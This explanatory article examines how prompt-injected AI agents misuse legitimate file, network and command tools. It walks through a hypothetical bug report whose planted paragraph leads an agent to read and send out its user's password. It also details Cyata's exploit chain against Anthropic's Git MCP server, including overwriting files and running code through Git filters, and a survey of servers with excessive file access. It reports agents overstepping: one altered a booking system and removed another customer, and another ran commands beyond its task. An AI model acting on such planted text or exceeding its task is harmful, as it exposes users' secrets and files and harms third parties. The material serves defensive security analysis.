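# How manipulated AI agents misuse legitimate file, network and command tools

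## Agents, tools and prompt injection

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to read a file, fetch a web page or run a command. Programmers use agents to find and repair faults in source code, and offices use them to sort e-mail and answer support requests. The same tools can do harm if someone other than the user steers the agent. An attacker who plants crafted text in a web page or bug report may get the agent to open a private file and send the contents to a stranger, even though every tool works as intended.

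Security specialists call this technique prompt injection. The resulting harm is capability abuse, the use of a legitimate tool beyond its intended purpose. "Capability" here means what a tool can actually do to files, networks or running programs, regardless of its description.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in an application that gives it a text containing the user's request and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and parameters. The model continues this text with either an ordinary answer or a structured request to call a tool with certain arguments, such as a file-reading tool with a file's path. If the model requests a tool, the application runs it, or passes the request to another program that does, and appends the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer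 text, and the cycle repeats until it produces an answer instead of a request.

The model never opens a file itself. An ordinary program opens it under the operating system's usual rules, which apply regardless of why the model requested the file. The result is then added to the text the model uses to choose its next step, so a page the agent fetched earlier can affect what it does now. Agents need this to look something up and act on it, but attackers also exploit it.

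Developers once had to write a separate connector for each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, replaces those connectors. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now governs MCP, describes it as one shared contract. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol. Despite the name, many of these servers run on the user's own computer, with the permissions of the account that started them. Under the *Tools* specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client inside the application requests the server's list of tools, the model selects one, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result that the client passes to the model.

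*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites Stein's count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the share of tools that change something in the outside world, rather than only fetch or process information, rose from 27% to 65%. Stein counted available tools, whether or not agents used them, and MCP is only one way to give an agent tools. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, sees almost no reason to use MCP with a full terminal agent such as Claude Code or Codex, which can run commands directly. Everything below about authority also applies to the built-in tools of such agents.

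### Files, networks and processes

A tool with file capability can read, create, change or delete files. The account it runs under usually determines which files it can reach. On most personal computers, a program that a user starts can open nearly everything the user can open, including documents, source code, and the files where other programs store passwords and access keys.

Network capability lets a tool contact other computers to fetch or send data. The tool has the same network access as the machine it runs on, so it may be able to reach internal services that outsiders cannot. It often holds login tokens for online services too. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, gives the example of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The user grants this server blanket access, so its tools may read and write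 in all of the user's repositories, private and public, even if the task concerns only one.

Process capability, the power to start other programs, is the broadest, because those programs can read files and open connections. An agent that can run commands therefore has file and network capability too, even if its tool list includes neither. Models sometimes use a broader tool when a narrower one would do. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, including separate ones for reading files, writing files and running commands. On a task that needed only the file tools, the agent overstepped the task's scope by running commands in four of ten runs.

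A program's ambient authority is the set of permissions it holds because of the account or machine it runs on, not because anyone granted them for the task. A common example is an access key that an administrator stores in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to each program as it starts. Any command the agent runs can then read the key. Goel writes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T its set of tools, E the environment in which they run and P the privileges available there. According to Goel, risk arises when P exceeds the minimum that the task requires and the agent uses the excess through T, particularly when untrusted text influences the agent.

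The remedy is least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program should have only the authority its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, puts strict adherence to this rule at the centre of its advice on agents. Its example of breaking the rule is a calendar assistant that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The rule is hard to apply fully. A coding agent, which edits source code and usually runs commands, has to run tests, and that means starting programs that nobody has listed in advance. Goel acknowledges that such surplus authority is hard to constrain without breaking the agent's function. Least privilege for agents is therefore a matter of degree, and the risk depends a good deal on how easily an outsider can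 exploit the surplus authority.

### Instructions and data in one text

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the one talking to the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives a hypothetical example of an agent that installs security updates and so can write almost anywhere on a company's machines. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and also delete the firewall's logs. The employee doesn't have permission to modify those logs, but the agent does, so it carries out both requests.

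In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the agent writes something that the agent will later read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiter whose system scores job applications with a language model. One candidate hides an instruction in his CV for the model to approve it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 for security professionals who he thought were wrong to compare prompt injection to SQL injection.

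Prompt injection is analogous to SQL injection, an attack on databases that goes back nearly thirty years. If a website builds a database command by pasting in what a visitor typed, a visitor can type a fragment of a command and the database will execute it. Parameterised queries solve this problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database engine cannot interpret any of the text as part of the command.

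A language model has no such second channel. Its input is a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and it only predicts the next token from the previous ones. An application can put the developer's instructions first and wrap the CV in labels that mark it as data, but those labels are tokens in the same sequence. Developers can also train a model to give their instructions priority. This changes how likely the model is to comply with a planted instruction, but nothing in the model makes compliance impossible. Filters that search for known attack phrases do worse, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

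David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. His argument rests on how present models work, so a different architecture could change that conclusion. Experiment supports him at least in showing that the attack is not hard to produce against current models. When Goel placed instructions in the files of a code repository and left the agent without defences, it acted outside its task in nine of ten runs. Ten runs of one model in a scenario Goel designed cannot establish a general rate, and later tests with many more attempts give a better idea of how much the rate varies.

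### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has authority and is tricked by someone who lacks it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics on its own use. To let it write the statistics file, the staff had given it permission to write anywhere in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler also let each customer name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

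Hardy examines the possible culprits and blames none of them. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler an additional permission for an unrelated purpose. He concludes that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer and its own standing permission, and could not specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two sources.

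Hardy proposed replacing bare file names and standing permissions with an object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would hand the compiler such an object for the output file. Hardy called it a "capability", an older and narrower sense of the word than the one used here. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show the arrangement on a modern system, where a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. The compiler needs no ambient authority to write to that file, and a customer who cannot open the billing file cannot pass it to the compiler.

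An agent that reads a stranger's text while holding its user's permissions is in the same position as the Tymshare compiler, but its weakness is harder to repair. The compiler was confused through a single parameter, the name of the output file, so a programmer could find and fix the fault. In an agent, any sentence in the text may affect any argument of any later tool call. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that designers should assume that, at worst, a prompt injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is sound, but an agent that had just read a public bug report would lose access to the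 private source code it needs to fix the bug.

MCP's security guidance, Model Context Protocol (2025), uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense. There it means an attack on servers that log in to another service on the user's behalf, in which the user's earlier consent lets an attacker gain access without a new consent prompt.

### What an approval covers

Most applications put a person somewhere in the loop, but that person cannot be relied on as the missing boundary. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call and that the application show the user a call's inputs before sending it, to prevent data leaks. It does require servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. However, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, according to both its own documentation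 and the NSA.

The word "approval" also covers two different acts. A user who connects a server to an application approves a source of tools, usually once. The NSA found that a trusted server can often change what it does or which data it reaches without new approval. A user who clicks "allow" on a single call approves only that call with those inputs, but this does not reduce what the tool can reach. If the call starts a test script, the script runs with all the authority of the account, and the user may have approved it by name without knowing its contents. When many prompts appear in a row, people also start to click through them without reading, which Goel and others call approval fatigue. To relieve it, applications offer an option to allow a tool from then on. The result resembles what the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance calls a stale "allow" decision, which still applies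 after the conditions it was made under have changed.

Some applications decide when to ask the user for approval based on annotations, short hints that a server attaches to its tools. According to Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, these describe whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside its local environment. The server's author writes the annotations, so under the specification, applications should distrust them unless they trust the server. Even an accurate annotation describes only one tool. Hungerford and colleagues observe that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk comes from the session as a whole rather than from any single server.

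### A bug report with a planted instruction

In a hypothetical case, Maria maintains a small program and receives bug reports on a public website where anyone can post. Her agent runs on her laptop under her own account, with one tool that reads files and another that sends web requests. She asks it to summarise the newest report. The person who posted it has included a paragraph for any AI system that might read it. There, they present reading a certain settings file and sending its contents to a certain address as a routine part of diagnosing the fault.

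1. *Maria connects the tools.* This happened some weeks ago. She checked their names and descriptions. Nobody checked which files the reading tool can reach, and it can reach whatever her account can.
2. *The agent fetches the report.* The model proposes a web request. The application checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, then asks Maria. She sees the address of her own bug tracker, approves, and ticks the box that allows web requests for the rest of the session.
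3. *The report comes back.* The application compares the result with the format that the tool declares. The format calls for a string of text, and the planted paragraph is a string of text. A filter looks for well-known attack phrases and finds none.
4. *The agent reads the settings file.* The model's text now holds Maria's request and the stranger's paragraph, and the model proposes to read the file. The tool could refuse paths outside the project folder, but its author built in no such limit. The operating system checks whether Maria's account may open the file, which it may. The application does not ask her, because the tool carries a read-only hint.
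5. *The agent sends the contents.* The file contains the password for Maria's web hosting, which is now part of the model's text. The model proposes a web request to the stranger's address with the password inside. Maria would probably refuse if she saw it, but her approval from step 2 still applies and no question appears. Her firewall passes the request as ordinary web traffic.
6. *The agent answers.* The model writes an accurate summary. Maria can check it against the report and will find nothing wrong. The log, if there is one, lists permitted calls by permitted tools under her name.

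If the model ignores the paragraph, nothing happens beyond step 3. If it complies, no later check is designed to catch the misuse. The application checks the form of each call and the operating system checks the account, but nothing that could block a call compares its purpose with what Maria asked for. Neither tool is defective. Acharya and Gupta call this pattern capability chaining and give a nearly identical example, in which a tool that reads files is combined with one that sends e-mail.

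Two limits would also have stopped this attack, even with the model fully under the stranger's influence. A reading tool confined to the project folder would have stopped it at step 4, provided that the settings file was outside that folder. A rule about the session would have stopped it at step 5. Hungerford and colleagues quote one from a reader's comment, under which the application blocks any action that could carry data out once an agent has taken in untrusted content, or asks a person about each one. Maria would then have been asked about an unfamiliar address. But she would also be asked each time the agent fetched a page after reading a bug report, which would bring back the fatigue that made her tick the box.

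### Malicious tools and honest mistakes

Maria's tools were legitimate, and someone manipulated her agent. Both conditions matter because similar-looking problems need different remedies. If the tool itself is malicious, the user has installed an attacker's program, and the remedy is to vet software before installing it. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, puts attacks that exploit the confusion of instructions and data, attacks that manipulate a tool's interface, and malicious add-ons and packages in separate classes.

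Real cases can fall into more than one class. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server's tool descriptions contained instructions that led the agent to extract the user's messages from the trusted server. This part of the case is capability abuse, because the tool that returned the messages was legitimate and worked as designed.

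An agent can also overstep without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve places beyond the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. Least privilege would have helped here as well, but there was no planted text to find and no outsider directing the agent. Truong-Le and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors from their review for a similar reason. Errors and attacks can be hard to tell apart afterwards, because the list of tool calls may look the same in both cases. An investigator needs the text the agent read before it acted, which only some applications keep.

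## The Git tool server that reached files outside its repository

A reading tool confined to the project folder would have protected Maria's password. Anthropic's official MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes in files, had a setting that appeared to impose such a limit, but it did not restrict access until December 2025. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, which the security company published in January 2026, describes this fault and two others. An attacker could exploit all three by planting text where an agent would read it, such as in a bug report or a project's introductory file. The agent could then read or destroy files unrelated to the project. If the agent also had a tool for writing files, the attacker could run their own program on the user's machine.

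### Git and the configured repository

Git keeps the history of a folder of files. After changing some files, a programmer stages them to mark them for the next version, then commits them to record that version. Git can list the line-by-line differences between two versions, called a diff. It can also keep several lines of development, called branches, side by side. When the programmer switches branches, Git rewrites the files in the folder to match.

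A folder with such a history is a repository. Git stores the history and the repository's settings in a hidden subfolder, and any folder becomes a repository once Git creates that subfolder inside it.

The server, mcp-server-git, offers these operations to an agent as tools. Anthropic's *mcp-server-git 2026.1.14* (2026) lists twelve, including tools for staging, committing, showing diffs and switching branches, but none for sending anything to another computer. Each tool takes a repository's path as an argument, so the model names a repository in every call. The user can also name one when starting the server. The example settings in PyPI's *mcp-server-git*, the public Python package index's download page for an earlier version, show how.

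Most people would expect the path the user set to limit the paths the model could use. The server's own code had to enforce that limit, because the operating system does not impose it on a program that runs under the user's account.

### Three missing checks

The server opened the repository at whatever path a tool call gave, without checking that path against the one the user had configured. An agent set up for one project could therefore read and change any other repository on the machine, though this flaw alone gave access only to folders that were already repositories. MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-68145 (a CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability).

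A second flaw removed that restriction. The server's tool for creating repositories accepted any location that the server process could write to. According to the record for CVE-2025-68143, MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), once a folder became a repository, the other Git tools would work on it too.

The third flaw was that the server's diff tool let callers pass options to Git. Git is a command-line program, and it treats arguments that begin with a dash as options, which change what it does. The diff tool was meant to receive the name of a branch or version, but it passed whatever it received to Git unchanged, including text that Git would read as an option. One of Git's options writes the diff to a file and replaces the file's existing contents. MITRE's *mcp-server-git argument injection* (2025), the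 record for CVE-2025-68144, lists the same fault in the tool that switches branches.

This last flaw closely resembles Hardy's story of the Tymshare compiler. In both, a program with standing permission to write let its caller choose the output file. Tymshare's compiler offered this choice on purpose, but the diff tool's developer probably never thought of the tool as having an output file.

### How ordinary operations do harm

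To read a private file, an attacker needs the agent to create a repository in the folder that holds the file, stage the file, and ask for a diff of what it has staged. The new repository has no earlier version to compare with, so the diff contains the whole file. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace this sequence for the folder where a user keeps login keys for other computers. They confirmed the flaw in the tool that creates repositories by reading the code, not running the attack, but Cyata had independently reached the same result.

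Programmers perform each of these operations every day, and the calls after the first look normal because the agent names the new repository and asks for files that are inside it. Huang and colleagues point out that a check that compared the files only with the newly chosen repository would find no violation, because the violation happened earlier, when the agent created a repository outside the user's workspace. A useful check has to compare the repository's location with something the model cannot choose, such as the path the user configured.

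Cyata says that this part of the attack brings files into the model's context, the text it works from, but does not directly exfiltrate them. If the model runs on a provider's computers, the contents go there too, but the attacker still hasn't received them. He needs the agent to send them out, for example through a web request, as in Maria's case, or in a reply it posts publicly. The Git server doesn't provide a way to do this, so whether he can steal the contents depends on the agent's other tools.

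Cyata found two ways for an attacker to destroy a file without needing a way to send data out. One uses the diff tool with the option that redirects its output to the target file. The diff is usually empty, so the target file ends up empty too. Cyata calls this deletion, but MITRE's term, "overwriting", is more exact because the file keeps its name and loses its contents.

The other method relies on how Git rewrites a folder when someone switches branches. The agent turns the folder into a repository, commits the target file on a new branch only, and then switches back to the original branch. That branch doesn't contain the file, so Git removes it from the folder. In Cyata's example, the file lists the keys that can be used to log in to the machine, and losing it could lock the owner out. Unlike the first method, this one leaves a copy in Git's hidden subfolder, so an owner who understands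 what happened can recover the file.

Running a program was harder, and the Git server could not do it alone. Cyata's researchers first considered hooks, which are programs that Git runs at certain moments, such as just before a commit. But the operating system runs a hook only if its file is marked as executable, and the file-writing tools available to agents did not set that mark. The researchers then looked for a Git feature that runs commands without the mark, and found filters. A filter is a command, named in a repository's settings, that Git runs on files as it stages them or restores them to the folder, for example to convert their format. Git passes the command to the system's command interpreter, so no file has to be marked as executable.

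In the resulting attack, the agent creates a repository in a folder that its file-writing tool can reach. It uses that tool to add a filter to the repository's settings and to write the attacker's script and a file for the filter to act on. When the agent stages that file, Git runs the script. The script has the user's full permissions and can open its own network connections, so the limit on exfiltration no longer applies.

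### Why the combination is dangerous

The file-writing tool could put any text into a file but could not start a program. The Git server could cause programs to start, but only those named in a repository's settings, which it had no tool for editing. Someone reviewing the file-writing tool could reasonably conclude that a text file does nothing until somebody runs it, but that holds only if no other tool treats certain text files as instructions. Someone reviewing staging could reasonably conclude that Git runs only what the repository's owner has set up, but that holds only if no other tool lets an outsider write the settings.

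Here a file on disk connects the two tools, whereas in Maria's case the agent carried a password from one tool to the other through the model's text. The session rule that would have stopped the attack on Maria restricts only actions that could carry data out. It would probably not stop this attack in time, because writing a settings file and staging another file send nothing out. The data would leave later, through a program that makes no tool calls and that the rule does not cover.

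Reviewing tools one at a time cannot find such combinations, because a tool that writes attacker-controlled text and a tool that later reads it may together exceed their permissions even though each stays within its own. Reviewing tools together quickly becomes a lot of work. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, not counting longer chains or the order of the calls. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their own testing method examines selected tools and call sequences but does not search systematically for chains across tools.

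Requiring the user to approve each call separately would not help much either. Running a program this way takes at least six calls, so the user would have at least six chances to notice. A request to create a repository in an odd place might arouse suspicion, but the call that runs the script is a request to stage a file, which would not seem unusual.

Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, told The Hacker News that the flaws "work out of the box". This is true of reading and overwriting files, which require only the Git server, but running a program requires a second tool. Cyata argues that most setups had one, either Anthropic's official Filesystem server or a code editor's built-in file-writing function, though it gives no figures. This is plausible for coding agents, which have to write files to edit source code. Cyata adds that some of these ways of writing files have become more restricted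 since its research.

### From the first report to the fixes

Before Cyata noticed the problem, a user had complained publicly that the server ignored the configured path and gave access to the whole disk. The programmer sparesparrow proposed a fix in *Resolve #604 Running mcp-server-git with uvx gives full disk access*. A maintainer labelled the proposal an "enhancement" on 27 March 2025 and changed the label to "bug" on 8 July. The project's reviewers were still discussing it on 25 July.

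Cyata sent its first report to Anthropic on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive vulnerability reports. It covered the unchecked path and the way the creation tool exposed files. The next day the report was marked "informative", the platform's label for useful information that does not call for a fix. Cyata's researchers then looked for more direct harm, and on 6 July they sent a second report with the overwriting flaw and the method for running a program. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September.

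The first of two fixes, in version 2025.9.25, removed the tool for creating repositories because, according to MITRE's record, the server is intended only for existing ones. Removal is about the most reliable fix, since a tool that no longer exists can't be misused, and users lose little because they can still create repositories themselves. Huang and colleagues report that one of their co-authors wrote this patch, so their account of the flaw comes partly from someone who helped to fix it.

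The September change left the other two flaws in place. 0dd's *Fix: Git Server Path Restriction*, the code change that deleted the tool, did not restrict the path, and the server still accepted whatever repository location the call gave. Miggo, a vulnerability database, lists versions up to 2025.11.25 as affected by the missing path check. A user who updated in September therefore remained exposed for nearly three months.

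On 17 December, 176 days after Cyata's first report, the developers committed the remaining fixes and the three flaws received CVE identifiers. The server now finds the real locations of both the configured path and the requested path, and refuses the call unless the requested location lies within the configured one. If it compared only the paths as written, a symbolic link (a folder entry that points to somewhere else on the disk) inside the permitted repository could lead out of it while its path looked acceptable.

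The server now rejects any text meant for Git that begins with a dash, then uses Git to check that any other text identifies an existing version or branch. The second check is stronger because it accepts only valid versions and branches, so it doesn't depend on anyone anticipating every harmful input.

The sources disagree about the first fixed version. MITRE's record, written before the release, gives 2025.12.17, while GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* and Cyata give 2025.12.18. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* puts the cut-off at 8 December, which is too early by either account. Users need a later version anyway, because the release of 14 January 2026 fixed another flaw, CVE-2026-27735, in the tool that stages files.

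The path check also works only for users who configure a path. The server's 2026 documentation, *Git*, prominently warns that without one, the server reads and writes any repository its process can reach. It advises users to set a path whenever the agent handles content they do not fully trust, but it also includes example settings for the code editors VS Code and Zed that start the server without one. Anyone who copies those settings runs an unconfined server unless the editor or operating system restricts it. Another VS Code example runs the server in a container that can access only the current project folder. The fix that sparesparrow proposed would have limited the server to approved folders even when the user configured nothing.

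The fixes did not change how Git treats filters. The agent can no longer turn any folder into a repository, but if its file-writing tool can edit the settings of a repository that the Git server may use, combining the two tools still creates the same danger. This is an inference from how filters work, not a reported attack on the fixed version. It explains why Cyata advises users to check which servers run together as well as to update. Cyata also recommends watching for hidden .git folders where nobody keeps a repository, since they may be a sign of the attack.

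### An ordinary bug with an unusual attacker

A programmer might object that this has little to do with AI, since the server's developers failed to check their inputs, as web developers have done for decades. The public records support this reading. They list two of the flaws under a standard category for programs that fail to keep a path inside a permitted directory, and the third under one for programs that let data pass as command options. None of the descriptions mentions prompt injection. The user who first complained about the ignored setting found the problem without an attack, and the fixes are short, conventional code that works regardless of what the model does. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix.

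The objection is right about the repair but doesn't explain how an attacker could choose the server's arguments. Git lets users create a repository in any folder, and save a diff to any file, that they have permission to write to. Nobody calls this a vulnerability in Git, because the person choosing the arguments also owns the files. The server's missing checks become dangerous when someone else can choose the arguments, as any visitor to a public website might. A local server like this one ordinarily receives calls only from programs run by its own user, so strangers couldn't supply arguments. Prompt injection gives strangers a way to influence the arguments, because the model that fills them in also reads bug reports, web pages and other people's code.

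MITRE's record describes the arguments passed to Git as "user-controlled", the usual phrase for input that a program should not trust. The phrase is slightly misleading here, because the user in this kind of attack has typed none of the arguments and may never see them. The severity scores in the records fit the case better, since they are based on an attacker who works over a network and has no privileges on the machine.

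Huang and colleagues distinguish injection, which influences the argument the model passes to the tool, from the server defect, which determines what that argument can reach. The attacks Cyata described need both. Repairing the server made sense because a path check gives the same result every time, while a model's resistance to planted text varies. But the check only compares locations. If planted text persuades an agent to commit a harmful change inside the configured repository, the repaired server carries out the call because the path is valid and the branch exists.

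There is little evidence on how often an attacker would succeed. The entries that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to all three records on 18 December 2025 list exploitation as "none", but CISA made them before Cyata published the details, so they do not cover what happened afterwards. Cyata assumes that the injection works and gives no attack success rate. Huang and colleagues also begin their tests at the point where the agent makes the harmful call. The research therefore shows what a manipulated agent could do with the Git server, but not how reliably a model would follow planted text through six calls in the right order.

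## A survey of tool servers with more file access than they declare

The flaws in Anthropic's Git server might be unusual among the thousands of MCP servers. Huang and colleagues, who traced one of those flaws, also looked for similar faults in other public MCP servers. They began with 21,097 listings in nine registries, which are online directories of servers, and confirmed 150 cases in which a tool reached files outside its apparent purpose. They call the fault filesystem capability laundering because a tool with a harmless description gives an attacker file access that the user never agreed to.

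### What counts as laundering

A tool launders file access if an attacker who influences its arguments can make it read or write files beyond what its description and deployment justify. The deployment includes the server's version, its launch settings, the folder the user meant it to work in, and the files on disk at the start.

Huang and colleagues also put this in symbols. Let t be a tool and a the arguments of one call. E(t, a) is the set of things the call does to files, each recorded as a file paired with "read" or "write". Reach(t) combines these sets for all the arguments that an attacker can influence through content the agent reads. B(t; d) is the set of reads and writes that the tool's description justifies in deployment d. The tool launders file access when

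Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d)

which means that Reach contains at least one read or write that B does not. If the server refuses a call before touching a file, the call adds nothing to Reach, so a sound path check prevents laundering.

The result depends heavily on B. If a tool openly offers to read any file the user can read, B includes all of those files, so reading them is not laundering, however dangerous the tool is. Maria's file-reading tool may have been like this. The stranger's use of it was capability abuse, but it was laundering only if the tool's description or settings limited it to her project.

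Few descriptions say which folders a tool may touch, so this limit usually has to be inferred from other evidence. Huang and colleagues treat launch settings, documented workspace folders and existing path checks as strong evidence, and a tool's name as weak. If a user starts a notes server with the path of a notes folder, the limit is clear. A tool called "read_build_log" probably has a limit too, but nobody can tell from its name which folders hold build logs.

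*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares descriptions with code in 2,214 servers and finds that mismatches and undeclared side effects are widespread. Such a comparison can still miss excessive file access, because a tool described as staging files matches its description even when the files belong to somebody else's project.

### From server category to path check

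Huang and colleagues looked for this gap at three layers. At the first layer, a language model sorted servers into twelve categories by function and separately flagged those whose tools appeared to handle files. Flagged servers outside the file category became candidates for closer inspection. The second layer covers individual tools whose arguments allow more access than the operation requires.

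At the third layer, the developer has written a path check but an attacker can get past it. Anthropic's Filesystem server, which offers general file tools within folders the user allows, checked whether the requested path began with the same characters as an allowed folder's path, so permission for a folder named "project" also gave access to a neighbouring folder named "project-old". Cymulate, the security company that discovered this flaw (CVE-2025-53110), also found a way past the server's check on symbolic links (CVE-2025-53109).

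The layers overlap, since a tool with a defeated check also reaches beyond its scope. To measure the accuracy of their automated classifiers, Huang and colleagues labelled about 300 examples by hand for each of the last two layers. The tool classifier was correct for 99.5% of the tools it flagged and found 97.1% of those it should have flagged. For defeated checks, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. These figures measure how well the classifiers label tools and code, not whether an attack works. The researchers had no labelled examples for the server categories, so the first layer's accuracy is unknown.

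### The staging tool

CVE-2026-27735 is a second-layer fault in the Git server's tool for staging files, which takes a repository's path and a list of files. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), versions before 2026.1.14 did not check that the listed files were inside the repository. The server passed the list to GitPython, a library that lets Python programs work with Git. If a path led outside the repository, GitPython read the file and stored its contents in the repository's database. Git's own command-line program rejects such paths, so the developers fixed the flaw by using that program to stage files instead.

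The path check that the developers added in December 2025 could not stop this attack, because it tests only the repository's location. The repository is the correct one, but the listed file is outside it.

Suppose a user starts the server for one project folder. B then allows the staging tool to read and write in that folder and to read the libraries the server needs to run. An attacker causes the file list to include a login key from the user's home directory. The call reads the key, which is outside B, so the tool meets the definition.

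Staging a file returns only an acknowledgement, so the attack requires a second call to retrieve the staged diff, which shows the key to the agent. Huang and colleagues therefore extend their definition of a disclosure from single calls to stated sequences of calls.

As with the earlier Git flaws, the attacker then needs a way to get the contents out. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) points to a later commit and push. Pushing uploads new versions to another computer. The Git server has no tool for this, but programmers do it routinely. If the agent commits the staged key and the user pushes without inspecting the commit, the user uploads the key too. The attacker can then get the key if he can read the repository that receives it, as anyone can when the project is public.

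MITRE's record rates the flaw 6.4 out of 10 (medium). CISA's entry in the record, dated 26 February 2026, lists exploitation as "none". Huang and colleagues demonstrated the disclosure on an unpatched version with a fake credential. They did not observe an attack.

### Three runs for each candidate

To find candidates, the researchers had a language model read the servers' source code and mark places where a file path passed in a tool call reached a file operation without an adequate check. They then kept mainly tools that accepted a path, seemed able to return a file's contents and could run on a local machine.

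For each candidate, a language model drafted a file-access boundary to test against, using the server's launch settings and the tool's arguments and description. The researchers' software widened the boundary to cover files the server needs in order to run, then placed a fake credential outside it and a harmless file inside it.

The test uses a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine places on what a program can reach. Here the sandbox enforced the inferred boundary on macOS. Each candidate went through three runs:

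1. *The malicious call without the sandbox.* The response must contain the fake credential, which shows that the tool can disclose it.
2. *A harmless call inside the sandbox.* The tool must do its normal work on the permitted file. Without this run, a sandbox that blocked everything would look like a success.
3. *The malicious call inside the sandbox.* The credential must be absent from the response. The response may contain an explicit refusal from the operating system, or simply disclose nothing.

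The staging tool allowed all three runs. In the first, staging a file and then running a diff returned the credential. In the second, the same steps worked normally on a project file. In the third, the operating system denied permission.

Huang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the three runs together establish genuine vulnerabilities, because the inferred boundary determines both where the credential goes and what the sandbox blocks. If the model draws the boundary too narrowly around a tool meant to read files anywhere, the tool returns the credential in the first run, works on the permitted file in the second and fails in the third. The test then counts the tool as vulnerable although it works as intended. A boundary that is too wide can hide a real violation. The researchers acknowledge that both errors can occur but did not measure how often the boundaries were correct. The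 problem is smaller for tools like the Git server's, where the user has configured a folder and few people would argue that a login key outside it is in scope.

A language model varied the form of the malicious argument until it worked or the attempts ran out. Most of the successful attacks were simple. In 144 of the 150 confirmed cases a plain path was enough, while the other six needed the path inside a valid document or other structured file. Only 38 cases involved getting past an explicit check in the source code. In 14 cases the evidence was something other than the credential's exact text, such as a file the tool had written.

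Because the tests begin with the harmful call, the 150 cases don't show how often an attacker could manipulate an agent into making it.

### What the numbers count

The study's headline numbers count different things, so dividing one by another can mislead.

| Number | Unit | Condition for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 21,097 | Server listings | Present in one of nine registries |
| 4,806 | Servers | Started successfully, listed their tools and went through classification |
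| 787 | Servers | Seemed to handle files but lacked the file category |
| 150 | Pairs of one tool and one inferred boundary | Passed the three runs |
| 13 | Reports to developers, which may each cover several tools | Chosen by the researchers for disclosure |

In 787 of the 4,806 servers (16.4%), the tools seem to use files although the server's category does not mention them. This figure does not measure how many servers are vulnerable. Many of the 787 have a good reason to use files. For example, a server that gives an agent a memory has to store that memory somewhere, and saving it in its own folder harms nobody.

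The 787 also exclude every server in the file category, even one whose path check is as weak as the Filesystem server's once was. A language model supplied both the categories and the signs of file use. The 16.4% could therefore be higher or lower than the true rate of vulnerable servers, and the study offers no way to tell which.

The 150 cases came from a wider pool than those 787 servers. The researchers reviewed the source code of 4,292 servers of all categories and flagged 2,818, nearly two-thirds. A flag is only a suspicion, and some of the flagged code fetches web addresses and cannot disclose a local file. The researchers then tested selected candidates but do not report how many. Dividing 150 by 4,806 gives about 3%, but this isn't a vulnerability rate either, because it divides tools by servers and ignores that the researchers tested only selected candidates.

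The sample is also narrower than the catalogue. Only 7,222 listings led to open-source servers that the researchers could try to run locally. Of these, 86.3% of the Python servers started, but only 11.9% of the Rust servers did. One registry, PulseMCP, supplied 84% of the servers that started. The results cover popular kinds of local server that are easy to install, and may not hold for servers used inside companies or those that run on a provider's computers.

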